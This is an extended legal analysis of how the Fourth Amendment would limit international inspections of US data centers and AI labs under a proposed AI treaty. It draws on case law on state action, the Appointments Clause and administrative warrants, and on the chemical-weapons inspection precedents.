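# The Fourth Amendment and International Inspection of Private US Facilities, Including Data Centers and AI Labs

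## What treaty inspectors would ask for and what the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment limits the government's power to search people, homes and businesses, so it also limits what the United States can promise other countries about entry to private property on American soil. International inspectors have already visited American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and American nuclear sites under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For each regime, Congress passed a statute that sets out how inspectors gain entry and what happens if the owner refuses.

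Some researchers now want a comparable agreement for artificial intelligence. Inspectors would enter data centers, which house the chips companies use to train and run AI models, and perhaps the offices of AI laboratories. No treaty in force appears to provide for such visits, so any account of how the Fourth Amendment would apply to them has to rely on analogies to older cases and statutes.

### The amendment and its vocabulary

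The amendment dates from 1791 and consists of one sentence:

> The right of the people to be secure in their persons, houses, papers ...

Lawyers divide the Fourth Amendment's single sentence into two clauses after the word "violated". The first, the Reasonableness Clause, forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The second, the Warrant Clause, sets conditions that every warrant must meet. Neither clause specifies when officials need a warrant, so the Supreme Court supplied a rule that a search without a judge's prior approval is unreasonable unless a recognized exception applies. The legal scholar Akhil Amar argued in 1994 that this rule contradicts the history. In his account, the founding generation distrusted warrants because they shielded officials from lawsuits, and asked only that searches be reasonable. The Court has not adopted his view for all searches, but it has often relied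 on reasonableness alone for inspections of businesses, and many of the cases on these inspections depend on which clause governs.

A *search* occurs when officials physically intrude on a protected place to gain information, as officers did in *United States v. Jones* (2012) when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. A search also occurs when officials invade a reasonable expectation of privacy, even if they never enter. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court held that FBI agents had searched a man in a public telephone booth by using a microphone attached to the outside. A government inspector who walks into a server hall to count chips physically intrudes, so the inspection is a search even if the company has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the chip count. A *seizure* of property is a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it, such as taking a chip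 away for analysis.

*Probable cause* means, roughly, a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a violation in a particular place. A *warrant* is a judge's written authorization to search or seize, and a criminal search warrant requires probable cause. Officers usually apply *ex parte*, meaning the judge hears only their side. The company may learn of the warrant when officers arrive with it, and it can usually contest the search only afterwards.

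Most treaty inspectors check whether what is in a building matches what the state has declared. They are not looking for evidence of a crime. In American law, this kind of entry is an *administrative inspection*. Since *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), judges can authorize one with an administrative warrant, which can be based on a neutral plan for selecting sites, without suspicion of the particular site.

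The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation can invoke the Fourth Amendment, although it cannot claim the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officials had taken a company's books and papers from its office without a valid warrant. A court ordered them to return the originals, but the government had already made copies, and it used what it had learned to subpoena the same documents. The Supreme Court refused to let the government benefit from the unlawful entry in this way. The ruling is relevant to AI laboratories because their most valuable property is information, which an inspector could take without removing any physical object.

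The Fourth Amendment restrains only government. Lawyers call this the *state action* requirement, and it is hard to apply when an inspector works for a foreign state or an international body.

### Why a treaty cannot settle the matter

*Reid v. Covert* (1957) is the main authority against the view that a ratified treaty could by itself give inspectors a right of entry. That view could rest on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which lists treaties alongside federal statutes as "the supreme Law of the Land".

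Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress, or any other branch, "from the restraints of the Constitution" when the Supreme Court ruled for Clarice Covert. She had killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England. An executive agreement with Britain let American military courts try servicemen's dependents, and a court-martial convicted her of murder without the civilian jury that the Constitution guarantees. The government argued partly that Congress could authorize the trial to carry out the agreement. Black reasoned that if an agreement could override the Constitution, treaty makers could amend it without going through the amendment process.

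Black had to address *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Court let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain after lower courts had struck down an earlier statute that had no treaty behind it. He answered that the bird treaty affected the division of power between the states and the national government and contradicted no specific prohibition in the Constitution. So a treaty may widen the subjects on which Congress can legislate, but it does not remove the individual rights that bind Congress on every subject.

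Black's opinion has limits as a precedent. Only three other justices joined it, so it is a plurality opinion. Justices Frankfurter and Harlan supplied the deciding votes but confined themselves to capital trials of civilian dependents in peacetime. The case also concerned trial by jury, not searches. But other decisions support the opinion's proposition about treaties. The Court had already remarked in *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890) that the treaty power does not reach what the Constitution forbids. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a majority quoted Black's sentence with approval when it struck down a ban on hostile signs near foreign embassies in Washington, which the ban's defenders had tied to duties under international law. Covert also had to establish that the Constitution protected her in England, which the owner of an American data center would not need to do.

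*Reid* does not settle which inspections are unreasonable. A court could well treat a treaty commitment as evidence of a weighty public interest in an inspection, and so as a reason to uphold it. If a court instead ruled for the owner and kept inspectors out, the treaty obligation would remain, and the United States could be in breach with no lawful way to comply. Drafters therefore have good reason to address the constitutional question before anyone signs.

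### Three kinds of inspection

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025, is detailed enough to show what AI inspectors might ask for. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. No government has adopted the draft, and they write that the political will for it does not exist.

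The draft would bind a coalition led by the United States and China to cap the computation used to train AI models, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. To allow verification of the caps, Article V covers any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

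**Routine inspection** is a scheduled or randomly selected check of a declared site, meaning a facility that its state has reported to the treaty body and opened to regular inspection. It requires no suspicion. Under Article V, each state would move all covered clusters into declared sites within 120 days, hand over a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors could visit the sites, check the inventory, and watch chips move between buildings, with 14 days' notice of each planned transfer. Companies could scrap broken chips only under supervision.

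A **challenge inspection** is a visit to a declared or undeclared site, requested by a party that alleges a violation. Article X requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The host state must then open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected and the requesting state must approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year unless the council changed the limit.

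An American judge would see several problems in that procedure. An agreement between two governments does not replace approval by a neutral magistrate, and "credible information" may not amount to probable cause. The Warrant Clause also requires someone to swear to the facts, which may come from an intelligence agency that would rather not show them to a court. An ex parte hearing would ease the secrecy problem because the owner would not be present, and a judge can act within a day. But if the judge refuses to issue a warrant, Article X contains no exception for the host state's constitutional procedures. Checks on people leaving the site raise a separate issue, because the amendment lists "persons" and "effects" separately and a warrant for a building does not automatically cover everyone who leaves it.

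**Continuous monitoring** relies on permanently installed devices or resident inspectors. Under Article VII, states accept continuous on-site verification of how all chips at declared sites are used, by means ranging from cameras to features built into the chips. Article IV requires an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, to approve in writing any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. Under Article IX, auditors from the two countries may also be embedded in selected high-risk organizations. A conventional warrant authorizes a particular search, so it is hard to use one to authorize monitoring with no end date.

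Some of the proposal doesn't fit under these headings. In an appendix on finding hidden chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspecting any facility with anomalously high power use should be straightforward, and that this might mean sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure that none conceals a data center. A smelter would not be a declared site, and high electricity use is normal for smelters, so it gives little reason to suspect any one of them. Even if these inspections were technically straightforward, they would be hard to justify in the United States without a warrant or the owners' consent.

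Versions of the treaty also differ on who approves a challenge inspection. Under the November 2025 draft, which has a two-country council, the United States would have approved every challenge inspection on its own territory. That makes it harder to argue that the inspection is not an act of the United States. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version on the If Anyone Builds It website, instead lets a majority of a 15-member council approve a challenge inspection, so the United States could face one it had voted against.

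The draft contains little on American constitutional law and nothing on the Fourth Amendment. Scher and colleagues mention the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, under which the government could take chips for public use if it paid for them, and they note an unresolved First Amendment dispute over secrecy rules for nuclear research. They cite the 1998 statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for regulating private industry. For continuous monitoring, they point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants and to federal meat inspectors. Both are good examples of a constant official presence in private businesses, but the inspectors are domestic and the industries have long been regulated. In the website version, they acknowledge that they are "not well-versed in international law".

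### The diplomatic situation in December 2026

In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments are apparently not discussing inspections. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither statement, as quoted, provides for access to anyone's facilities.

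Describing the agenda on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for international cooperation. The two presidents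 expected to meet again in Miami in December.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have proposed on-site inspection of AI facilities. Some AI companies admit outside evaluators, but by consent rather than under an agreement between states. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to their proposed agreement, with secure channels between American and Chinese officials in the second stage, trials of chip monitoring in the third and the full inspection scheme in the fourth. The incident channel would be an early step on that path, but the American president has publicly rejected the outcome it is meant to reach.

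### An example: a data center in Virginia

Suppose a company owns a 300-megawatt data center in Virginia. It leases half of the facility to an AI lab whose offices are in California, and uses the other half to serve its cloud customers, who rent computing power over the internet.

The site would far exceed the draft's threshold of 16 chips. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 300 megawatts could power almost 430,000 of them if nothing else in the building used electricity. If, more realistically, cooling, networking and other equipment take half the power, the lab's share would be about 107,000 chips. By the draft's estimates, a cluster of 100,000 chips could perform 10²² operations in about 100 seconds and reach the prohibited 10²⁴ in less than three hours. The draft gives priority to clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day of the agreement, so inspectors would come to the Virginia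 site at once.

Inspectors would want to count the chips in both halves of the building and then monitor how the owner, the lab and the customers use them. Each has different interests at stake. The owner controls entry to the building, the lab has its training code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the machines, and the customers have data there that may have nothing to do with AI.

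If the California offices hold researchers, documents and ordinary computers but no covered cluster, they are not a declared site and are not subject to routine inspection. Inspectors could still enter through a challenge inspection, for example after an employee reports a plan to hide a training run, or as embedded auditors if the treaty body classed the lab as high-risk. They would examine papers and question staff, and would have far less hardware to count.

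## When a foreign inspector's visit counts as a search by the US government

The owner of the Virginia data center could clearly invoke the Fourth Amendment against a federal agent. An inspector employed by China or an international agency is a harder case because the amendment applies only to American governments. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private detectives took a man's papers from his office and passed them to federal prosecutors. The Supreme Court found no Fourth Amendment violation because no official had taken part in the theft. Lower courts reason similarly about searches by foreign police. If the same reasoning covers treaty inspectors, the owner has no Fourth Amendment claim.

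The argument that the amendment applies is based on the help the US government would give the inspectors. A federal statute would require the owner to open the building, federal officials would escort the inspectors, and a federal court could punish the owner for refusing. The law professor David Koplow concluded in 1988 that inspectors with this kind of American help "stand precisely in the shoes of United States officials".

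### The argument that the search is foreign

Burrus Carnahan, in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991), disagreed with Koplow while the Chemical Weapons Convention was still a draft. He argued that inspections do not become American acts just because the United States consents to them in a treaty. He pointed out that the government may extradite a citizen for a trial that would not satisfy the Constitution. Under prisoner-exchange treaties, federal prisons may also hold Americans serving foreign sentences, even if an American court could not have used the same procedure to impose them.

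Carnahan relied most on cases about foreign police. American courts generally admit evidence from foreign searches unless the police's conduct shocks the conscience, or they acted as agents of American officials or in a joint venture with them. Defendants have seldom proved a joint venture. In *United States v. Marzano* (1976), the court treated a search as foreign even though FBI agents had supplied the information that led to it and were present for part of it. The court in *Birdsell v. United States* (1965) reached the same result where an American deputy sheriff had interpreted for Mexican police during the search.

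Carnahan thought courts should tolerate even more cooperation in arms control, because a government under inspection hopes the inspectors find nothing, whereas police forces working together all want to catch the suspect. He would apply the Fourth Amendment only if the United States "instigated or procured" the inspection or turned it into a federal search, for example if an American escort suggested more rooms to examine.

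The police in those cases searched in their own countries under their own laws, which weakens his argument. Mexican officers can enter a house in Mexico without US permission, but a Chinese inspector has no power to enter a locked building in Virginia unless American law grants it. The prison cases are closer because the prisoners are confined in the United States, but the exchange treaties required their consent.

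Under Carnahan's own test, any challenge inspection in Virginia under the November 2025 draft AI agreement would also count as a search by the US government, because the United States would help to procure the inspection by voting for it.

### Compulsion by statute

The Supreme Court's main decision on private searches under federal rules is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Ass'n* (1989). Federal regulations required railroads to take blood and urine samples from crews after serious accidents. Other provisions allowed but did not require railroads to test employees after lesser incidents or breaches of safety rules. The government argued that these optional tests were decisions by private employers.

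The Court held that the amendment covered these tests too, because the government had encouraged and participated in them rather than merely allowing them. The regulations overrode state laws and union contracts that would have prevented testing, and they barred railroads from bargaining away their authority to test. They also gave the government a right to some of the results and required employees who refused a test to leave safety-sensitive work. The Court then upheld the testing program without requiring warrants. Finding state action therefore establishes that the amendment applies, but a court must still decide whether the search is reasonable.

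A statute that punishes owners for excluding inspectors would involve more compulsion than the tests in *Skinner*, which were optional for the railroads. The government's case would be helped by the fact that treaty inspectors report to a foreign or international body, whereas the railroads' results could go to a federal agency. But the United States would still benefit, because it would be compelling the search to get its own inspectors into sites abroad.

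Carnahan's position has better support if Congress merely permits inspections without requiring them. In *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), the Court found no state action when a New York warehouse planned to sell a customer's stored goods for unpaid charges, as a state statute permitted. A law that only protected inspectors from trespass suits might resemble that statute. But it would also let owners lock inspectors out, which would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that depends on access.

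### Escorts and joint searches

An escort alone is weaker evidence of state action than a statutory duty to admit inspectors, and what the escort does matters. In *Byars v. United States* (1927), a federal prohibition agent joined local officers who were searching a house under a defective state warrant. The Supreme Court treated the operation as if it were the agent's own. In *United States v. Peterson* (1987), a federal appeals court found that American drug agents had entered a joint venture with Philippine police, because the agents helped daily to translate and decode wiretapped calls and advised on their relevance. The court then judged the wiretaps largely by Philippine law, which would make little sense for a search inside the United States.

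The 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, requires an FBI agent to accompany each inspection team except at plants that destroy the government's own chemical weapons. The US National Authority must authorize each inspection. President Clinton assigned that role to the State Department in an executive order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, that also authorizes the Secretary of Commerce to obtain and execute warrants for inspections of facilities that the Commerce Department regulates.

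A court would not have to treat these arrangements as a concession that the amendment applies. Carnahan recommended a warrant procedure partly to protect inspections from a constitutional challenge if his main argument failed. But it is hard to call an entry purely foreign when an American official executes the warrant.

### Why *Verdugo-Urquidez* does not help the inspectors

The government might cite *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply the amendment to a search by American drug agents and Mexican police. The agents had no American warrant when they searched the Mexican homes of René Verdugo-Urquidez, a suspected smuggler then in custody in California. Chief Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion treated the agents' conduct as American and held, without relying on Mexican participation, that the amendment does not protect a nonresident foreigner's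 property abroad.

Rehnquist read "the people" in the amendment to mean members of the national community and others with a sufficient connection to it. An American company that owns a building in Virginia meets that test. A foreign cloud provider with a long-standing business there would also have a good claim to protection, though the Court did not decide the status of foreign companies.

Two of the justices who voted for the government gave reasons that depended on the search taking place in Mexico. According to a summary by NCJRS, the Justice Department's criminal-justice reference service, Justice Kennedy cited the lack of local judges who could issue a warrant and the different expectations of privacy abroad. Justice Stevens thought the search was reasonable because Mexican authorities cooperated. Kennedy's reasons don't apply in Virginia, where a federal magistrate is available and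 American expectations of privacy apply.

Part of the decision even favors the owner. Rehnquist wrote that a violation is "fully accomplished" when an unreasonable intrusion occurs, whether or not anyone wants evidence for a trial. Treaty inspectors therefore could not avoid the amendment's limits by promising not to prosecute anyone.

### How the answer changes with the facts

Suppose an inspector arrives in Virginia alone and Congress has passed no statute giving him access. The owner can turn him away. If he forces his way in without American help, he commits a trespass, but the United States has not searched the building. If a statute required the owner to admit him, the absence of an escort would change little, because the government would still be compelling the owner to let him in.

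A federal officer might escort an inspector who has no legal power to enter. An officer who drives the inspector to the site and interprets resembles the deputy sheriff in *Birdsell*, but one who chooses which server racks to open has joined the search. Courts might well be stricter here than they were in cases about searches abroad, since the inspector and the officer are both on American soil and the officer is subject to the amendment wherever he goes in the building.

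A private auditor hired by the treaty body may count as a government actor, depending on where the right of access comes from. Utilities that check their own equipment on a customer's property, and airlines that inspect parcels under their ordinary commercial rights, do not act for the government. When the government orders an airline to search, courts may treat the airline as a government actor. An auditor who enters the California lab under a contract the lab freely signed is therefore probably a private party, while one whom federal law requires the lab to admit is probably a government actor. Cases in between are harder to decide under *Skinner*, for instance if officials threatened to delay an export license until the lab signed.

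If a lab invites a foreign government's evaluators to test a model and American officials play no part, there is no American state action. The invitation would usually also count as consent, at least for property the lab controls. But if an American agency asks the evaluators to copy particular files, there would be state action, because they would be acting as its agents.

### The Appointments Clause objection

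In *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), the law professor John Yoo raised a separate objection to the chemical inspections, based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, that a warrant does not resolve. The clause requires the President to nominate "Officers of the United States" and the Senate to confirm them, but Congress may let the President alone, the courts or heads of departments appoint lesser officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court defined an officer as any appointee "exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States".

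Yoo argued that international inspectors exercise that kind of authority without any such appointment. The bills then before Congress would let them enter private plants, read documents and question staff, and would forbid interference. Their organization would choose the sites. The President could not dismiss an inspector who abused these powers, and Congress could not cut the inspector's salary. Yoo saw the clause as partly a way for voters to hold someone responsible for the use of federal power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, made the same objection to a proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

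The Justice Department had already told the Senate in 1996 that the Appointments Clause governs people who hold positions in the federal government, and that an international civil servant does not hold one. Yoo answered that, under that reading, Congress could evade *Buckley* by giving the Federal Election Commission's powers to a private advocacy group.

Later case law gives the department some support. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court asked both whether an official held a continuing position established by law and whether he exercised significant authority. An inspector who visits Virginia for a week holds no continuing American position, but a resident inspector is a closer case. *Lucia* does not fully answer Yoo's concern about unaccountable power, which would remain even if the inspector were not technically an officer.

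Another reply is that American officials keep the coercive power and the inspectors only observe. The 1998 act fits this description fairly well, because the National Authority must authorize each inspection and the President may object to an individual inspector, an objection no court can review. The Supreme Court accepted a comparable arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company helped run a telephone subsidy but a federal agency kept the power to make final decisions.

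But the U.S. Code also provides that a designated inspector "may inspect" any site subject to inspection under the Convention, which Yoo could call a grant of federal authority. American control may also be partly a formality, because an official who blocked an inspection the treaty requires could put the United States in breach.

This reply makes the Fourth Amendment harder to avoid. The more control American officials have, the easier it is to deny that a foreigner wields federal power, but also to call the search American. Carnahan's argument has the opposite effect. If the inspection is essentially foreign, Yoo can ask how a foreigner acquired legal power over an American building. A government that expects to obtain warrants anyway would do better to keep control and accept that the amendment applies.

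This defense would not work for every part of the November 2025 draft. If the Chinese inspector refused to approve a training run, a private American company could not go ahead with it, even if the US government was willing to allow it. Yoo would apply the clause to people with discretion over the legal rights and duties of private parties, and a veto fits that description much better than counting chips does. Congress could reduce the problem by making the Chinese inspector's view advisory and leaving the binding decision to an American official, but China might not accept that.

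Yoo suggested other solutions. Inspectors could rely on voluntary agreements with owners, but these would not help with a challenge inspection when the owner refuses. Congress could bar prosecutors from using what inspectors find, which would separate treaty verification from law enforcement. Yoo also considered changing property law so that owners had no right to exclude inspectors, but warned that owners might be entitled to compensation. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) strengthens that warning. The Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter it, though it distinguished government inspections that are reasonable searches or conditions of a permit.

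### What an owner can do if inspectors go too far

Suppose an inspector in Virginia has a right to count chips but copies part of the lab's training code. An injunction against the American officials who run the visit would be most useful before the copying, and federal law generally allows suits against the government for relief other than money. Afterwards, a court could exclude unlawfully obtained evidence from a criminal trial, but that wouldn't help a lab that isn't prosecuted and whose code is already abroad.

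The inspector will probably be immune from suit. The 1990 draft of the chemical convention, as Carnahan describes it, protected inspectors from arrest during their stay and, after they left, only for official acts. Stealing trade secrets might not count as an official act, but the inspector could be home before anyone noticed the theft. An international organization can waive its inspectors' immunity. If the inspector worked for China, China would presumably decide whether to waive it, and China might have benefited from the theft.

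A suit against the inspector's employer might also fail. US law generally gives designated international organizations the same immunity as foreign states, unless a treaty gives them more. That immunity has an exception for wrongful acts that damage property in the United States, but Carnahan doubted that it covers secrets stolen in the United States and used abroad. The employer could also claim the immunity that protects discretionary decisions.

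Ordinary law also offers no easy claim against the United States. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the usual route for suing over wrongs by federal employees, does not cover a foreign inspector. Since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), courts have rarely allowed new kinds of damages claims against individual federal officers for constitutional violations. Trade secrets are property, so the government must pay if it takes them, but it could argue that the inspector took them.

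Congress removed several of these obstacles for chemical companies. Under the U.S. Code, a court hearing a claim for taken property must treat action under the Convention as action by the United States for a public purpose. The company must make a prima facie case that inspectors took or divulged its proprietary information, and the government must then disprove the claim. The company must also give a year's notice before suing, and American officials seek redress through diplomacy during that year. Courts can also award damages for torts by inspectors, including constitutional ones, and the government may not plead sovereign immunity.

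The act is meant to recover the money from those responsible. If an inspector's conduct makes the United States liable, the inspector faces financial and trade sanctions for at least ten years. A foreign government that knowingly helped to disclose the secrets faces sanctions for at least five years, unless it pays full compensation or the President waives the sanctions for national security reasons.

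None of this would cover an AI inspection unless Congress passed similar provisions for the new treaty. Carnahan suggested another model, based on NATO's rules for damage by visiting troops. Under those rules, the host government pays its injured citizen under its own law, and the visiting force's government reimburses 75 percent. An American lab could bring its claim at home under this model, and the United States would have a reason not to inflate the award because it would pay the remaining quarter.

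## Administrative warrants: Camara, See and Barlow's

If the Fourth Amendment applies to a treaty inspection and the owner refuses entry, the government will usually need a warrant, which for most routine inspections will be an administrative one. The Supreme Court approved this kind of warrant in 1967 in *Camara*, which concerned an apartment in San Francisco, and *See*, which concerned a warehouse in Seattle. In 1978, it applied the same approach to federal workplace inspectors in *Barlow's*.

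### *Camara* and the break with *Frank*

In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the conviction of a Baltimore homeowner who had refused to let a health inspector in without a warrant. The inspector had seen severe decay and a pile of rodent feces at the house. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that such inspections touched only the "periphery" of the interests the Constitution protects, because the inspector was not looking for evidence of a crime.

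The Court reconsidered that reasoning in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). In November 1963, an inspector came to a San Francisco apartment building for an annual inspection. The manager told him that Roland Camara, who leased the ground floor, was living in the back of it, allegedly in violation of the building's occupancy permit. Camara refused three times to admit inspectors without a warrant. The city charged him with a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to six months in jail, or both.

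By six votes to three, the Court held that the city could not punish Camara for refusing a warrantless inspection, and it overruled *Frank* to that extent. Justice White, for the majority, found it strange that the amendment should fully protect people only when the police suspect them of a crime. He added that housing inspections can lead to prosecution. He also noted that, without a warrant, Camara had no way to tell whether the city needed to inspect his rooms, how far the inspector could go, or whether anyone had authorized the visit. Camara could find out only by refusing and risking a conviction.

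Camara also argued that a judge should issue a warrant only if the inspector had probable cause to believe that his own rooms violated the code. The Court disagreed. If cities had to meet that standard, they could no longer inspect whole neighborhoods, and White accepted that this was the only effective way to enforce a housing code. He gave three reasons for calling area inspections reasonable:

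- Courts and the public had accepted them for a long time.
- The public interest required cities to find every dangerous condition, and no other method was likely to work. Faulty wiring, for example, is not visible from the street, and the occupant may not know about it.
- The inspections were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime, so they invaded privacy less than a police search.

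From this he concluded that probable cause exists if a dwelling meets "reasonable legislative or administrative standards" for an area inspection. A city could base those standards on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighborhood. It did not need to know the condition of the particular apartment.

Some of White's reasons apply to AI inspections better than others. Officials have no long history of counting chips in data centers. The argument from necessity is stronger, because satellites and power meters may reveal a large data center but not which chips are in it or what they are computing. Counting chips is also fairly impersonal, but reading a lab's training code is much more intrusive, so the case for treating it like a housing inspection is weaker.

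### *See* and business premises

*See v. Seattle* (1967) extended the rule to commercial property. The fire department wanted to inspect Norman See's locked warehouse during a routine canvass of the city. He refused and received a suspended $100 fine. The Washington Supreme Court had upheld his conviction partly because it thought businesses deserved less protection than homes.

White compared the inspection to an administrative subpoena, an agency's written demand for a company's records. The agency must limit the subpoena to relevant documents and describe them specifically. The company can also ask a court to review the demand before being penalized for refusing, which lawyers now call *precompliance review*. White saw no reason to protect a company less when an official wants to enter its building than when he asks for its records. The government therefore needs a warrant procedure to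 compel entry to the parts of a business that are closed to the public.

White wrote in the opinion that officials might reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes, and he did not question licensing programs that require an inspection before a business can open.

Justice Clark dissented in both cases, joined by Justices Harlan and Stewart. He called the new warrants a pretense, predicting that cities would print them in pads of a thousand with a blank for the street number and that magistrates would sign whatever they received. He also expected many more people to refuse entry. Fewer than ten people a year had refused in San Francisco, where the law required them to admit inspectors. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants had refused 2,540 of 16,171 requests, about one in six.

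Clark's worry about volume matters little for a treaty that allows a few dozen inspections a year. His other objection is harder to dismiss, because if a judge approves every inspection that satisfies a plan, the warrant protects the owner only as well as the plan does.

### *Barlow's* and the workplace inspectors

In 1975, an inspector from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) came to an electrical and plumbing contractor's shop in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about his company, and the inspector said no, it had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let him into the work area without a warrant and cited the Bill of Rights, which hung on his office wall, according to Time's *Inspectors may need warrants*. He then ignored a federal judge's order to admit the inspector and sued to stop the inspection.

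The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let inspectors enter any covered workplace at reasonable times and did not mention warrants. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that inspectors needed a warrant to use this power when the owner did not consent. White again wrote for the majority. The vote was five to three, according to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978).

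The government first argued that every workplace fell under an exception for closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms dealing. White replied that the exception covered unusual businesses and could not extend to all of interstate commerce.

The government also argued that inspections depended on surprise. OSHA inspectors arrived unannounced because an employer with advance warning could hide a hazard or fix it for the day, and sending the inspector away to get a warrant would give the employer that warning. White pointed out that the Labor Department's own regulations already required an inspector who was refused entry to stop and report it, so that officials could consider going to court. The department had evidently decided it could accept some delay. It could also obtain a warrant ex parte and return without notice.

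White expected most businesses to keep admitting inspectors voluntarily. When one refused, the agency would not have to prove probable cause in the criminal sense, so he doubted that obtaining warrants would take up an unmanageable amount of its time.

The government also argued that a warrant would add little, because the Act already required inspections to be reasonable. White answered that the Act gave officials "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. A warrant would show the owner that a neutral judge had checked the inspection against the statute and a plan with specific neutral criteria. These criteria are rules for selecting sites, fixed in advance so that officials can't pick them at will. The warrant would also state the limits of the search.

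Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist. In his view, the Warrant Clause requires probable cause, and the Court had diluted that requirement so that it could insist on warrants for inspections that rest on no suspicion. He would have asked only whether the inspections were reasonable under the amendment's first clause, and he would have deferred to Congress's judgment that warrantless inspections were necessary. He argued that a warrant would give an employer little information beyond what the statute and the inspector's credentials already provided.

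He also found a weakness in White's answers about surprise and the burden of getting warrants. Employers with something to hide are the most likely to use a right to refuse inspection. The agency could preserve surprise by getting a warrant before every visit, but then White could no longer argue that widespread consent would keep the burden low.

Getting warrants in advance would add little burden to AI inspections, and surprise matters more for records than for chips. A company could not easily empty a hall of tens of thousands of chips while an official went to court, but it could stop a training run and delete the records within minutes. An agency that wants those records should therefore arrive with a warrant. *Camara* allows this, since White wrote that officials should normally seek a warrant only after being refused entry, unless they have a satisfactory reason to seek immediate entry.

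### The two routes to an administrative warrant

Under *Barlow's*, an agency can obtain an administrative warrant by showing either that it has specific evidence of an existing violation or that it chose the site under a reasonable plan based on specific neutral criteria.

Specific evidence might be a complaint from an employee who has seen the hazard. It doesn't have to meet the criminal standard of probable cause, but a judge has to look at the particular accusation, partly to make sure the agency isn't using it to harass the company. The inspection must also bear some relation to what the complaint alleges.

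A warrant based on an inspection plan does not require an accusation against the company. The Eighth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, summarized the test in *Donovan v. Trinity Industries Inc* (1987). The plan must be neutral and rest on specific criteria, and the warrant application must clearly explain how inspecting the company fits the plan. Because the plan guards against harassment, courts have generally let these inspections cover the entire workplace.

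Neither kind of administrative warrant is enough once officials are gathering evidence for a prosecution. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Court said that fire officials could use an administrative warrant to find the cause of a fire but needed a criminal warrant to search for evidence of arson. An administrative warrant would be enough for a routine count of chips. A challenge inspection could require a criminal warrant if Congress made the alleged training run a crime and officials wanted to prosecute.

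### How courts have reviewed inspection plans

The most useful decision for anyone designing an inspection plan is the Fifth Circuit's *In the Matter of Industrial Steel Products Co., Inc.* (1988), which upheld OSHA's national safety inspection program. Two steel companies, one in Louisiana and one in Texas, had refused entry and then asked the courts to cancel the warrants.

OSHA ranked the industries in each state by the number of workdays lost to injury and illness, then took the names of companies in those industries from a commercial directory. Regional offices could add or delete a company only on listed grounds, such as closure or a safety inspection in the past two years. Any other deletion needed approval from senior officials. Each office drew 90 percent of its inspections from the top of the high-hazard list. It chose another 5 percent at random from low-hazard manufacturers and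 5 percent from businesses outside manufacturing, so that no company could feel entirely safe from inspection. At the site, inspectors looked at the injury records first and left if the company's rate was below average. To discourage false records, they fully inspected every tenth company regardless of its records.

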